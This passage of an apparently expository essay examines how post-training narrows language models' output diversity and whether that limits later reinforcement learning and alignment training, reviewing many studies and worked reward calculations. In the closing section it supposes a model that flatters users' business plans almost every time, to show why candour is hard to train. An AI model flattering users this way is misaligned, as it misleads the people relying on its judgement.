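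RLHF substantially reduced the diversity of outputs for a single prompt compared with supervised fine-tuning. It also reduced diversity across prompts, measured by comparing one output from each prompt, but by less and only on some metrics. Despite this loss, RLHF did better than supervised fine-tuning on unfamiliar inputs.

Kirk and colleagues started measuring after supervised fine-tuning, the stage at which Think lost most of its output diversity. Their experiment shows that RLHF can reduce diversity further, but it doesn't measure what share of the total loss RLHF causes. The result also depends on the task. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) point out in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* that the same experiments found a reduction for summaries but no meaningful difference for following instructions.

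### Fewer errors or fewer good answers

Karouzos and colleagues tested whether the models had lost diversity only because they stopped giving bad answers, which would be an improvement. They used six tasks where a program can check correctness, and calculated embedding distance over all sixteen answers, then over the correct ones alone.

On GSM8K, the average distance across all answers fell by 0.121, from 0.172 in the base model to 0.051 in Think. Across correct answers alone, it fell by 0.085, from 0.135 to 0.050. By these averages, about 70% of the loss remains when incorrect answers are excluded. The study's text gives somewhat different shares than its tables imply, and the difference is large for one programming task.

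| Task | Loss remaining among correct answers, from the text | Same share, from the published averages |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (short programs) | Under 10% | About 10% for Instruct |
| MBPP (short programs) | 38% | 62–65% |
| Three sets of mathematics problems | 57–64% | 60–71% |
| IFEval (instructions with checkable constraints) | 83% | 91–95% |

For MBPP, the higher figure is more plausible. The researchers also compared the syntax trees of correct programs, which represent the code's structure regardless of names and layout. On MBPP, the average distance between trees fell from 0.93 to 0.59 in Think and to 0.69 in Instruct. On HumanEval, it fell only from 0.59 to 0.53 in Think and barely changed in Instruct.

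The results differ between tasks because unacceptable answers made up more of the base model's variety on HumanEval than on IFEval. Fewer than one in five of its HumanEval answers passed the tests, so most of its variety there consisted of broken programs. (The estimate for its correct programs therefore rests on relatively few problems, probably the easier ones.) IFEval accepts any answer that meets the stated constraints, for instance on format, so two acceptable answers can have almost nothing in common. Removing the unacceptable ones takes away little of the variety, and nearly all of the loss is a narrowing among acceptable answers.

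The objection is therefore right about HumanEval and mostly wrong about IFEval. It is unclear whether it applies to stories or contested topics, because no program can separate the errors from the rest. On prompts from PRISM, a collection of conversations about values and disputed questions, Think lost 78% of its diversity.

The two parts of the loss, however, affect later training differently. If the next stage rewards correct answers, removing errors reduces the selectable variance, while narrowing among correct answers leaves it unchanged because they all earn 1. On GSM8K, 52% of the base model's answers were correct, so the average selectable variance within a prompt could be as high as $0.52\times0.48\approx0.25$. For Think, with 93% correct, it could be at most 0.065.

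If the next stage instead rewards clarity, brevity or an unusual method, narrowing among correct answers removes differences that training would have used. This is what the study calls "genuine narrowing", and it could hinder a change of goal, while the removal of errors mostly reflects progress towards the original goal. The study did not score answers for any such later goal, so it can show that the range of answers shrank but not how much useful variance was lost.

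### More varied wording, and models that are too diverse

On the story prompts, Think's distinct n-gram score rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A developer who measured only wording would have concluded that post-training greatly increased the model's diversity.

Results were less uniform on a third measure, in which an AI classifier judged whether pairs of answers contradicted each other. A score above 1 means that contradictions outweighed agreement. On PRISM, the base model scored 1.09, Think 1.04 and Instruct 0.95. Think's answers had become much closer in meaning by embedding distance, but they still made conflicting claims. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether these conflicts reflected a range of opinions or inconsistency.

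Embedding distance can understate diversity because two answers to the same question share a topic and often a format. A 2025 paper by Jiang and colleagues argued that language models converge on the same ideas, and it treated a similarity above 0.8 as a sign of convergence. In a critique, *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that 20% to 32% of pairs with different ideas also exceeded that threshold when both answered the same prompt. They still found a real effect, since the original paper's pairs exceeded it two to three times as often.

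This criticism applies less to the Olmo 3 study, which compares checkpoints on identical prompts instead of relying on a fixed threshold. But the criticism does mean that a small embedding distance is poor evidence that sixteen answers contain only one idea.

Whether a model is too uniform also depends on what it should resemble. Skobelev and colleagues compared models with people by dividing the average similarity between two of a model's answers to a prompt by the average similarity between two human answers to the same prompt. If this "collision ratio" is above 1, the model's answers are less diverse than people's.

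They tested four small instruction-tuned models on CodeNet, a collection of human solutions to programming problems. Before any further training, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so at least one post-trained model was more varied than human programmers. On three opinion surveys, by contrast, three of the four models had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. Fine-tuning on human answers moved the ratios towards 1 from both above and below.

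Their theory explains why. Let $C(p)$ be the average similarity, on a scale from 0 to 1, between two independent answers from the target distribution $p$, and $C(q)$ the same for the model $q$. Then

$$|C(p)-C(q)|\le\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}$$

If the KL divergence falls to 0.01, the two similarities differ by at most 0.1. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reduce this divergence, which averages over answers in the data and becomes very large if the model almost never gives one of them. The KL penalty in RLHF averages over the model's own answers, so it increases far less when the model leaves out an answer.

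With enough data, supervised fine-tuning reproduces the diversity of whatever it imitates, so it has no built-in tendency to narrow a model. This fits the fall in Olmo 3's diversity after training on two teachers and the partial rise after training on several sources. Preference training has no source to imitate. Its objective favours concentrated output, and Skobelev and colleagues note that this concentration persists however much preference data developers collect.

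A ratio below 1 does not necessarily help later training, because the extra variety in a model's programs might be odd code that would not score well under any reward function.

### Variation that a model has but does not express

A model that always gives the same answer may still be able to produce others. A similar situation in biology is cryptic genetic variation, which consists of genetic differences that have little or no effect on a trait until the environment or the rest of the genome changes. In the early 1950s, C. H. Waddington heated fruit-fly pupae for a few hours, and some of the adults lacked a small vein in the wing. The heat had exposed genetic differences that selection could not otherwise act on. Waddington bred from the flies without the vein and repeated the treatment each generation, and eventually some of their descendants lacked the vein without any heating.

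Unexpressed variation is the range of answers that a language model can still produce under some prompt or setting but almost never gives to the ordinary prompt. A softmax policy never assigns an answer a probability of exactly zero, so the practical question is whether the missing answers can be recovered at reasonable quality without extensive retraining.

The clearest evidence of unexpressed variation comes from models that can describe a distribution but cannot sample from it. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it returned 42 in 78% of calls. When they told it not to pick 42, it returned 37 in 52% of calls. When they asked for A 70% of the time and B 30%, it gave A in all 200 calls. It gave B every time when they reversed the proportions, so the instruction affected its output, but only through which option was more likely.

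They then tried ten prompts on five such tasks. Eight asked for one answer per call, with variations such as feedback on earlier errors or step-by-step reasoning, and the average distance from the target stayed between 0.43 and 0.52. The other two asked the model to give the whole distribution in one call, as a list of examples or as probabilities, and the distance fell to 0.03.

The contrast is less impressive given that the prompts for these tasks stated the target, and a model could describe the target by repeating the prompt. A survey test is more informative because the model had to supply the distribution itself.

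Jang and colleagues simulated responses to 100 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. The usual method, giving the model many descriptions of imaginary respondents and collecting one answer for each, produced an average distance of 0.46 from the real results. For 57% of the combinations of respondent and question, the model gave the same answer in all fifty repeated calls. Asking the model directly for the distribution of opinion, with no imaginary respondents, reduced the distance to 0.22.

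This direct request is essentially verbalized sampling, a prompting method that Zhang and colleagues proposed to get around raters' bias towards typical text. In verbalized sampling, the user asks for several possible answers with a probability for each, instead of a single answer. Jang and colleagues compared the direct request with verbalized sampling on the same questions and found no statistically significant difference. On these surveys, asking the model to state the distribution removed about half of the error. Shuffling the answer options and rewording the questions between calls, which still collects one answer at a time, removed 21%.

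The remaining error of 0.22 is substantial, and the model may estimate public opinion well by drawing on facts it has read about surveys. A person can know that 30% of voters hold a view without being able to argue for it convincingly. The result shows that information about the alternatives survives post-training, but not that the model could write good answers from each point of view, which is closer to what later reward training would require. Whether users can still steer a model towards such answers is a separate question, also relevant to alignment training.

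Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, found a similar gap in a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. For five of six common families of distribution, the model correctly stated the type and parameters of 90% to 100% of the targets. But when asked to flip a coin that should land heads 0.5% of the time, it gave heads a probability of 68%. The best of the prompts and sampling changes they tried removed only 19% of the error, and larger models did no better without extra training. Prompting can therefore elicit a correct description much more reliably than it can correct the probabilities the model samples from.

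Some alternatives still appear without any special prompt. Schaeffer and colleagues asked fifteen models for a metaphor about time, fifty times each. About 80% of the answers compared time to a river, but the rest included a pickpocket, a glacier, a calligrapher and more than twenty rarer images. The researchers argued that because these images already appeared under the default prompt, changing the prompt could make them more common. In their tests, prompting reliably raised measured diversity.

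Their pool is weaker evidence about any single model. Much of the variety came from five models that offered several metaphors in one answer. Among the 617 answers with only one metaphor, the river's share rose to 85%, and the effective number of images fell from 6.2 to 1.9. The researchers did not test whether each model had its own set of rarer images. Fifteen models can produce varied answers as a group even if each gives nearly the same answer every time, but reinforcement learning on one model could not use the variation in the others.

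### What does and does not bring the answers back

Karouzos and colleagues tested whether post-training had only hidden the missing variation behind a habit of careful reasoning. They gave Think an empty reasoning section, so that it had to answer at once, and concluded that this restored no diversity at any stage of training. On GSM8K, embedding distance rose from 0.051 to 0.052, and on PRISM from 0.091 to 0.102, against a base-model value of 0.408. Accuracy on GSM8K fell by 18 points.

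Summarisation is an exception in their tables. Diversity rose on all three summarisation tasks, and for summaries of Reddit posts it doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. But the share of these summaries that an AI judge preferred to a reference summary fell from 38% to 13%, and for summaries of news from CNN and the *Daily Mail* it fell from 98% to 50%. Some of the apparent recovery in diversity is probably just worse writing, so it gives little reason to think that good alternatives were hidden behind the reasoning.

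In the same test, Think without its reasoning and the RL-Zero version trained on mathematics each solved about 49% of algebra problems on the first attempt, so their diversity can be compared at equal accuracy. RL-Zero's correct answers were about twice as diverse. Taking the most common of sixteen answers raised RL-Zero's accuracy by 15 points and Think's by only 7. Think gained less from repeated sampling because it failed more of the problems on all sixteen attempts. It solved 68% at least once, compared with 79% for RL-Zero.

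Retraining restored more of the lost diversity. When developers fine-tuned the collapsed Think checkpoint on about 2.2 million examples from a broader set of sources to make Instruct, the model regained a median of 40% of what it had lost, though the amount varied greatly between tasks.

| Task | Share of the lost diversity regained |
|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 89% |
| Algebra | 85% |
| GSM8K | 40% |
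| Contested topics (PRISM) | 13% |
| Fiction | 12% |
| Requests from real users (WildBench) | −18% |

The recovery in algebra brought more varied correct answers as well as more errors. Accuracy fell from 76% to 56%, but embedding distance among correct answers rose from 0.051 to 0.110, almost the base model's 0.119. Fiction and contested topics, where variety is most valuable for its own sake, regained very little. DPO then removed most of the diversity that algebra had recovered.

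We cannot tell from this experiment whether the retraining exposed old variation or supplied new variation. The new examples came from several GPT models and other sources, so the checkpoint may have learned their answers. This would be like crossing a depleted flock with outside birds, which is a sound remedy but not evidence that the flock carried hidden variants. It would be better evidence of old variation if a small dataset restored a wide range of answers that it didn't contain, but the dataset here was nearly as large as the one that caused the collapse.

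### Why training needs variation in the samples

On-policy training, such as GRPO, updates a model using rewards on its own samples. An alternative that the model produces only under another prompt is not sampled under this one, so it receives no reward and contributes no selectable variance, however good it is.

A verbalizing prompt does not automatically restore the variance that GRPO needs. Suppose a model responds to it with the same well-balanced list of five answers in every call. The answers vary within each list, but the lists are identical, so a reward on whole responses would be equal across the group and the model would learn nothing from GRPO. A developer could have a program pick one answer from each list and reward that, but the update would apply to the choice from the list. It would change the model's reply to the original question only as far as the effect carries over through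 shared weights.

The training method of Arabi and colleagues shows how strict this limit is. They used GRPO to make a model's samples match a stated distribution. If the target probability of answer $x_i$ is $q(x_i)$, and a fraction $\hat p_{-i}(x_i)$ of the other samples in the group gave the same answer, the reward is

$$A_i=2\left(q(x_i)-\hat p_{-i}(x_i)\right)$$

The reward is positive for answers that the model gives too rarely and negative for those it gives too often. For a fair coin, if a group of eight samples has seven heads and one tail, each head gets a reward of about −0.71 and the tail gets 1. GRPO then subtracts the group's average of −0.5, which leaves each head with an advantage of about −0.21 and the tail with 1.5. This pushes the model strongly towards tails.

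If all eight samples are heads, each earns −1. The average is also −1, so every advantage is zero. The reward correctly penalizes the group for having far too many heads, and the model might describe a fair coin perfectly if asked, but the update doesn't make heads less likely. In the researchers' biased-coin example, the model started with a 68% chance of heads, so both outcomes appeared in its samples. Training lowered that chance to 4%, near the target of 0.5%.

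A developer can still use unexpressed variation by first getting it to appear in the samples. In the earlier worked example, preference training left only 0.43% of answers flagging uncertainty, and about 3% of groups of eight were mixed. If a different prompt could still elicit good answers that flag uncertainty, the developer could collect them and fine-tune the model to give them in response to the ordinary prompt. Raising their share to 10% would make 57% of groups mixed, and reinforcement learning could then raise the share further. Similarly, a treatment made the trait visible in Waddington's flies, and selection then made it appear without the treatment. But the developer has to know which answers to look for, as with Beam's refusals.

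## Whether lower diversity limits later reinforcement learning

If reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model samples, a model whose answers are all alike should gain less from it. Researchers can test this third premise of the comparison with breeding most easily when rewards are checkable, because they can run the same training from different checkpoints and count correct answers.

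### Slower learning, a lower ceiling or a different solution

Low diversity could limit later training in three ways, and each claim needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Learning is slower | Two starting points reach the same score under the same training, but one takes more steps |
| The reachable ceiling is lower | Both runs continue until they stop improving, and a gap remains even when each model gets many attempts |
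| The outcome is a different solution of equal quality | Final scores match, but the models solve problems in different ways |

Slow learning is easy to mistake for a limit on final performance. In the earlier two-answer example with the ordinary gradient, a policy that starts with a success rate of 0.1% takes about 77 times as long to reach 50% as one that starts at 10%. If a run stops before then, the gap between the two policies looks permanent, even though more training would have closed it.

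A clean test of whether lower diversity limits later reinforcement learning would change only diversity. Preference training also changes the average quality of answers, so comparing checkpoints from before and after preference training measures the combined effect. Developers mostly care about that effect, but a good result doesn't prove that the loss of diversity was harmless, because higher average quality may have outweighed the harm.

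### Reinforcement learning after DPO

*Olmo 3* (2025) provides the most direct comparison. It describes 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning on the 7-billion-parameter Think model, run once from the supervised fine-tuned checkpoint and once from the DPO checkpoint. The table gives average scores on ten benchmarks.

| Starting point | Before reinforcement learning | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
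| Supervised fine-tuning only | 70.1 | 71.9 | 1.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then DPO | 72.7 | 74.1 | 1.4 |

The DPO checkpoint gained slightly less but finished 2.2 points higher. It led on eight of the ten benchmarks, and the other two were within half a point. Each score comes from a single run, so the 0.4-point difference in gains means little.

The results varied by task. On Omega, a set of mathematics problems that the training targeted, both checkpoints ended at similar scores. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, the fine-tuned checkpoint rose from 57.6% to 62.4% and nearly caught up with the DPO checkpoint, which rose from 62.7% to 64.2%. On AlpacaEval, a test of chat answers that reinforcement learning did not improve, the DPO checkpoint kept its lead. These results show no sign that DPO limited the scores the model could reach through reinforcement learning, and on the targeted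 tasks DPO's main effect was a higher starting score.

The DPO checkpoint had lower entropy than the fine-tuned one, yet its pass@k on AIME was higher for every k up to 32. The preference data help explain this, because each preferred answer came from a 32-billion-parameter model and each rejected answer from a 0.6-billion-parameter one, so the pairs mostly contrasted good reasoning with bad. In a separate test, fine-tuning directly on the preferred answers lowered the average score from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. This stage taught the model to reason better, rather than to mildly prefer confident answers, and the later reinforcement learning also rewarded better reasoning.

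Olmo 3 Think is also a weak test of depletion, because DPO reduced its diversity much less than the Instruct variant's. But reinforcement learning after DPO still raised Instruct's score on AIME 2024 from 23.5% to 44.3%. Large gains are therefore possible after DPO has reduced a model's diversity, although they might have been larger without that reduction.

In *Thomson*, a report on models that Thomson Reuters built from open Qwen models, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether DPO had left room for reinforcement learning. They measured reward@k, the expected best reward among k answers, which extends pass@k to graded scores. They held the test prompts out of DPO and drew them from four kinds of task in the upcoming reinforcement learning stage, including summarisation and citation quality. The DPO checkpoint had a higher reward@k than its starting model at every k they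 tested.

A higher curve does not guarantee more selectable variance. Suppose a model earns 0.2 or 0.8 equally often before DPO and exactly 0.85 every time afterwards. Its reward@k has risen at every k, but its answers no longer differ in reward. The slope of the curve is more informative. The better of two rewards equals their average plus half the difference between them, so

$$\text{reward@2}-\text{reward@1}=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\left|r_1-r_2\right|$$

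where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the rewards of two independent answers to the same prompt. If rewards are 0 or 1, this equals $p(1-p)$, the selectable variance itself.

Chen and colleagues found that reward@k kept rising with k after DPO, which they take as evidence that the model had not collapsed onto a few responses. However, language models assigned many of the rewards, and their scores are noisy. The highest of k noisy scores tends to increase with k, so reward@k would rise somewhat even if every answer were identical.

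Chen and colleagues dealt with this noise when they designed their rewards. They scored each answer several times to estimate the judge's own variance, $\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}$, and compared it with the variance in expected score between answers to the same prompt:

$$\mathrm{SNR}^2=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{answers}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}}$$

They found this signal-to-noise ratio imperfect but useful for predicting whether a reward would improve during reinforcement learning. This supports leaving scoring noise out of the definition of selectable variance.

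The reward@k comparison measures the model's potential before reinforcement learning, not the final result. The DPO stages were also unusually favourable. Many preferred answers came from stronger models, so training could supply good answers that the starting model rarely gave. The second stage used a stronger KL penalty, a lower learning rate and a single pass through the data to protect existing abilities. In both Olmo 3 and Thomson, preference training improved the average and made good answers easier to find. Neither case shows what happens when it improves the average but makes good answers harder to find.

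### Base and instruction-tuned starting points

In the available comparisons, base models come close to the performance of their instruction-tuned versions under the same reinforcement learning but do not surpass it. If lower diversity were the main constraint on this training, the base models should eventually do better.

*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) compares reinforcement learning from three base models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and from versions of them already tuned with supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The training rewarded every model for meeting checkable constraints in its instructions, with no KL penalty. On IFEval, the base models finished at 88.2, 87.8 and 70.4, and their tuned counterparts at 92.2, 89.1 and 74.5.

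The pattern was similar for questions whose best answer depends on the user. *Training LLMs with Reinforcement Learning for Intent-Aware Personalized Question Answering* (2026) reports that tuned models learned faster at first and that base models gradually narrowed the gap, though the tuned models kept a modest advantage. Under the depletion argument, the tuned models should have learned more slowly than the base models.

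*Intern-S1* (2025), a report on a scientific model, examines whether a base model's greater output diversity helps reinforcement learning. It concludes that starting from a tuned model was slightly better overall. The two starting points gave similar results in one test. The tuned model led in another, and the developers guess that its earlier training had improved its coding. Both models received more supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, which may have evened out any difference in diversity.

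None of these comparisons isolates the effect of diversity, because tuning also trains a model on many worked examples and on the form an answer should take. The tuned model may therefore succeed more often from the start, which increases selectable variance when successes are rare. Raising the success rate on a prompt from 5% to 30% raises the variance from 0.0475 to 0.21, even if the answers become more alike in wording and style. For these tasks, at least, developers would have gained nothing by skipping post-training to preserve diversity.

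### Varied and uniform training examples

Experiments on supervised fine-tuning can isolate the effect of diversity better, because researchers can choose examples that make a model's later answers more or less varied while keeping the amount of data the same. These experiments test whether a narrower starting policy learns less during later reinforcement learning. They are only indirect evidence about preference training, because the narrowing comes from imitation.

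Zhang, Wu and Li (2026), in *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization*, compared correct solutions by their sequence of reasoning steps, using a program that summarised which kinds of step occurred in each solution and where. They selected two sets of solutions from the same pool, one with very different sequences and one with similar sequences. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on each set, then gave both copies the same reinforcement learning.

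Before reinforcement learning, researchers sampled eight answers to each of 64 mathematics prompts from two fine-tuned versions of OLMo3-7B. The version trained on diverse routes gave both right and wrong answers on 54.7% of prompts, compared with 46.9% for the version trained on similar routes and 51.6% for the model before fine-tuning. The diverse version had slightly lower average accuracy, so greater skill does not explain its higher share of prompts with mixed results. But the two fine-tuned versions differed by only five prompts (35 against 30), which could easily be chance.

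The differences after reinforcement learning were much larger, though the largest was between another pair of OLMo3-7B checkpoints, trained on automatically generated puzzles. On types of puzzle that neither version had seen in fine-tuning, the diverse version led by 16.9 points at pass@8. Over the whole test set, it solved 1,133 problems that the similar version missed, and missed only 53 that the similar version solved. The published overlap implies that the diverse version solved about 2,300 problems in total and the similar version about 1,220. These are single runs, but the result is too one-sided for the two versions to have merely found different solutions of equal quality.

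When one model wrote every candidate solution, the diverse selection still led by 3.39 to 6.17 points in average pass@8 over ten mathematics benchmarks, so the advantage did not depend on having several teachers. These runs had only 30 or 50 steps of reinforcement learning, so they show faster progress but cannot show that diversity raises the best performance reachable with longer training.

This result is limited evidence about ordinary training, partly because the similar set was deliberately narrow. The diverse selection improved average scores by 1.2% to 10.8%, in relative terms, over random selection and several other ways of choosing examples. Diverse examples may also teach a model methods it did not know. If so, the benefit came from adding useful variation, and the experiment is weaker evidence about the harm from losing variation that a model already had.

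Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*, changed the training rule but kept the same examples. Their method stops raising a token's probability once it is 28% above its value in a recent version of the model. This kept entropy higher than ordinary fine-tuning did. The table gives average scores on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model and method | Before reinforcement learning | After |
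|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ordinary | 47.99 | 52.40 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, proximal | 46.98 | 53.31 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, ordinary | 36.80 | 40.53 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, proximal | 35.93 | 41.77 |

In both models, the proximal method started about one point behind and finished about one point ahead. A developer who chose the checkpoint with the better starting average would have got a slightly worse model. Higher entropy may not be the only reason, because the method also preserved general abilities that ordinary fine-tuning damaged. Both models were also already instruction-tuned, so neither started with a base model's full range of answers.

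### Low diversity or lost trainability

A checkpoint can also learn poorly because its weights have become hard to change usefully. In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned EvoLM-4B, a small research model, on mathematics solutions for either 2 or 32 passes through the data, then applied the same reinforcement learning to both versions.

| | 2 passes | 32 passes |
|---|---|---|
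| Token entropy | 0.184 | 0.024 |
| Pass@1 on MATH-500 | 15.2% | 15.8% |
| Extra problems solved with repeated attempts | 15.3 points | 11.2 points |
| Average benchmark score before reinforcement learning | 9.1 | 10.0 |
| Average benchmark score after | 17.0 | 14.9 |

The over-trained checkpoint was ahead at the start of reinforcement learning but behind by the end. It also had much lower entropy and gained less from repeated attempts, so a shortage of selectable variance seems a natural explanation.

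The over-trained model had much larger gradients than the other model, yet its weights changed less. If most groups had earned identical rewards, its gradients should have been small, so a weak training signal was probably not the main problem. The large gradients are compatible with the theoretical bound, which also depends on how sharply a model's outputs respond to its weights. Successive updates may have pulled the weights in conflicting directions and largely cancelled out.

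Liu and colleagues call the problem a loss of plasticity, meaning that reinforcement learning can no longer reshape the model effectively. They found that prolonged fine-tuning had pushed a small share of the weights very far from their original values. Averaging the over-trained weights with the base model's before reinforcement learning raised the final score from 14.9 to 17.0. This result does not show whether the shifted weights or the lower output diversity caused the problem, because averaging changes both. A better test would compare checkpoints with nearly the same output distribution but very different weights.

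The effect was less consistent in a second experiment, where Qwen3-8B learned to use tools as a customer service agent. After reinforcement learning, the over-trained version did worse on retail tasks (70.3 versus 78.3) but better on airline tasks (19.9 versus 16.1). Thirty-two passes through the data is extreme. The experiment shows that low entropy can accompany poor learning, but it is weak evidence that ordinary preference training causes either the low diversity or the rigidity seen here.

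### Narrowing that spreads from solved to unsolved problems

Reinforcement learning can itself remove variation that it still needs. In *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) compared a training run with repeated sampling from the model before training. If the run samples 16 answers per question in each of $T$ passes, the fair comparison is $16T$ answers per question from the starting model. They counted the questions that each approach solved at least once.

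Reinforcement learning solved questions faster than plain sampling at first, but its progress then slowed and it ended up solving fewer questions overall. This happened on the training questions themselves, with both Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Base. Since the Qwen model is a base model, the effect does not require earlier preference training.

On unsolved questions, the trained model had tried fewer distinct final answers than the starting model. As it concentrated its answers on questions it could solve, the shared weights also made its answers less varied on those it could not. If each question had its own separate policy, training could not do worse than sampling, because questions with no correct answers so far produce no advantage and the model would keep sampling on them as before.

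This is a clear example of depletion across tasks. Training suppressed these answers as a side effect of success on other questions, although they had scored no lower than other answers to the same question, all of which had earned 0. Some of the suppressed answers would have been correct. Preference training on chat prompts could narrow a model's attempts at mathematics in the same way, although this experiment did not test that.

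Part of the loss was avoidable. Song and colleagues added a bonus for final answers that the model had rarely tried. If the model has given answer $a$ to question $x$ a total of $N(x,a)$ times, the bonus is

$$b(x,a)=\min\left\{1,\frac{1}{\sqrt{N(x,a)}}\right\}$$

On its own, the bonus helped the model solve more training questions but did not reliably improve test results. Subtracting a constant from it worked better. With a constant of 0.5, for example, training encourages answers the model has tried fewer than four times and discourages those it has tried more often. This version, and another that penalised repetition within a batch, beat ordinary GRPO on nearly all test measures from pass@1 to pass@32. The method suits mathematics because each question has few plausible final answers to count (fewer than 50 on average in these experiments), whereas essays have no comparable list of outcomes.

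### Sharpening and new solutions

How much a narrow start matters also depends on whether reinforcement learning can find solutions that the starting model would not. Yue and colleagues questioned in 2025 whether it can. According to the summary of their result in *From Base Rollouts to RL Reasoning* (2026), models trained on checkable rewards often beat base models when each gets a few attempts, but base models recover much of the gap when each gets many. Song and colleagues report that post-trained models can fall below their base models at around 512 attempts. On this view, training mainly makes answers the base model could already give more frequent, while some rarer ones become harder to reach.

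The title of *ProRL*, by Mingjie Liu, Shizhe Diao and colleagues, states the opposing view that prolonged reinforcement learning "expands reasoning boundaries".

The two sides can disagree about the same result because a limited number of attempts cannot distinguish a rare solution from a missing one. Suppose a base model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluation that allows 512 attempts has only a 5% chance of recording a success, so the problem would usually appear out of reach. If training raises the success rate to 50%, one researcher could call this a new solution and another could call it extreme sharpening. Allowing many attempts can also overstate the base model's ability, because when a question has few plausible final answers, a model may eventually give the right one through faulty reasoning.

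Later work suggests that whether reinforcement learning causes sharpening depends on the starting point. Bansal and colleagues tested two routes from the same pretraining checkpoint on GSM8K. After supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but lowered pass@32, as the sharpening view predicts. When they applied reinforcement learning directly to the pretraining checkpoint, both measures rose.

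The checkpoint without fine-tuning may simply have had more left to learn, so this result does not establish that fine-tuning had used up the variation needed for expansion. A test with 32 attempts also gives little evidence of what either model could do with thousands. Bansal and colleagues also found that models with higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally had higher pass@k afterwards. This fits the idea that training builds on what a model already samples, although greater general ability could raise both figures.

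*From Base Rollouts to RL Reasoning* argues that any such comparison needs to state its computing budget and should let the base model use better decoding and search methods as well as repeated sampling. The ranking may reverse at a different budget.

In the comparison with breeding, this dispute affects how lasting the damage from lost diversity would be. If reinforcement learning only makes the starting model's existing solutions more likely, an earlier training stage that removes rare successful ones limits what reinforcement learning can later achieve. If long training can find new solutions, the same loss mainly means that training takes longer.

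### When the limit binds

Reduced diversity matters little while a model still gives both successful and unsuccessful answers on many training prompts. It makes training compute-intensive when successes are so rare that most groups of answers to the same prompt contain none. Olmo 3's developers keep sampling until they have a full batch of answers from groups with differing rewards. With eight answers per group, the expected compute needed to get one such group rises steeply as successes become rarer.

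| Success rate | Answers generated per usable group |
|---|---|
| 10% | 14 |
| 1% | 104 |
| 0.1% | 1,004 |

Generating answers was already the slowest part of training. In one representative Olmo 3 run, a training step took about 1,000 seconds, of which only 125 were spent updating the model. A developer might accept a sevenfold increase in sampling for an important skill but would probably drop prompts that needed 70 times as much. The model would then learn the skills those prompts teach only if training on other prompts happened to help. In practice, slower learning would therefore limit the performance the model reaches, even if unlimited training could have overcome it.

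The direction of the earlier preference matters at least as much as its strength. Preference training does most harm when raters disliked the kind of answer that the later reward will favour. The Olmo 3 and Thomson comparisons do not test this case, because their developers chose preference data to improve the skills that reinforcement learning would later reward. Lower diversity is most likely to limit later reinforcement learning when the goal changes between stages, few prompts still elicit the new behaviour, and the developer has neither examples of it nor the budget to search for them.

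## Whether lower diversity limits later alignment training

The goal of alignment training often changes. Developers may first reward the answers that raters like best, and later want the model to admit mistakes, say when it is unsure, or fairly describe views that most raters reject. These are dispositions, or tendencies to behave a certain way across many kinds of prompt. A program can rarely check dispositions, so the reward usually comes from a reward model or an AI judge.

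Suppose a model praises users' business plans 999 times in 1,000, and its developers now want to reward candour. If they sample eight answers per prompt, fewer than one group of eight in 100 will contain a candid answer. In the other groups, the judge compares eight flattering answers that differ slightly in fluency or length, so training on them can change the model's style but doesn't make it more candid.

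Lower diversity may limit later training less if the behaviour still varies between prompts. A model that flatters almost every business plan may still criticise faulty code, and rewarding candour about code could affect its other answers because they depend on the same weights. Changing the behaviour is hardest when the model behaves the same way on every prompt the developers think to include.

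### Demonstrations and pairs written by others

The main reply is that developers can write candid answers themselves, or take them from another model, and train on those instead of waiting for the model to produce them. If each answer has its own logit, supervised fine-tuning raises the logit of a demonstrated answer $y$ in proportion to $1-\pi(y)$, where $\pi(y)$ is the model's probability of giving that answer, so the increase is largest when the answer is rare. For a candid answer that the model gives once in a million attempts, the gradient on the logit is almost 1, compared with about one millionth under an ordinary policy gradient with a reward of 1.

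DPO has a similar advantage. Let $h$ be the amount by which training has raised the log-odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one since the stage began. The pair's weight in the update is

$$\frac{\beta}{1+e^{\beta h}}$$

At the start of training $h=0$, so every pair has a weight of $\beta/2$, however rarely the model would write the preferred answer. After that, the weight depends on how much the relative likelihood of the two answers has changed since the start, not on how likely they are now. Suppose $\beta=0.3$ and the preferred, candid answer starts out 1,000 times less likely than the flattering one. By the time the two are equally likely, the weight has fallen by more than three quarters.

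Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tested how far preference pairs can shift the stances a model learned in supervised fine-tuning. They used Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. GPT-4o classified the models' answers to 550 questions, on topics such as immigration and abortion, as supportive, neutral or opposed. Two popular preference datasets hardly changed the models' stances. In most pairs, the preferred and rejected answers took similar positions and differed mainly in style.

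The researchers then had another model write a supporting and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. When the supporting answers were preferred, DPO raised a Llama model's support on immigration, which was already fairly common, by 53 percentage points. When they swapped the labels, the model moved partway towards opposition, but opposition did not become its main stance. Preference pairs written by another model can therefore introduce a stance that the trained model rarely takes, though less fully than they strengthen a common one.

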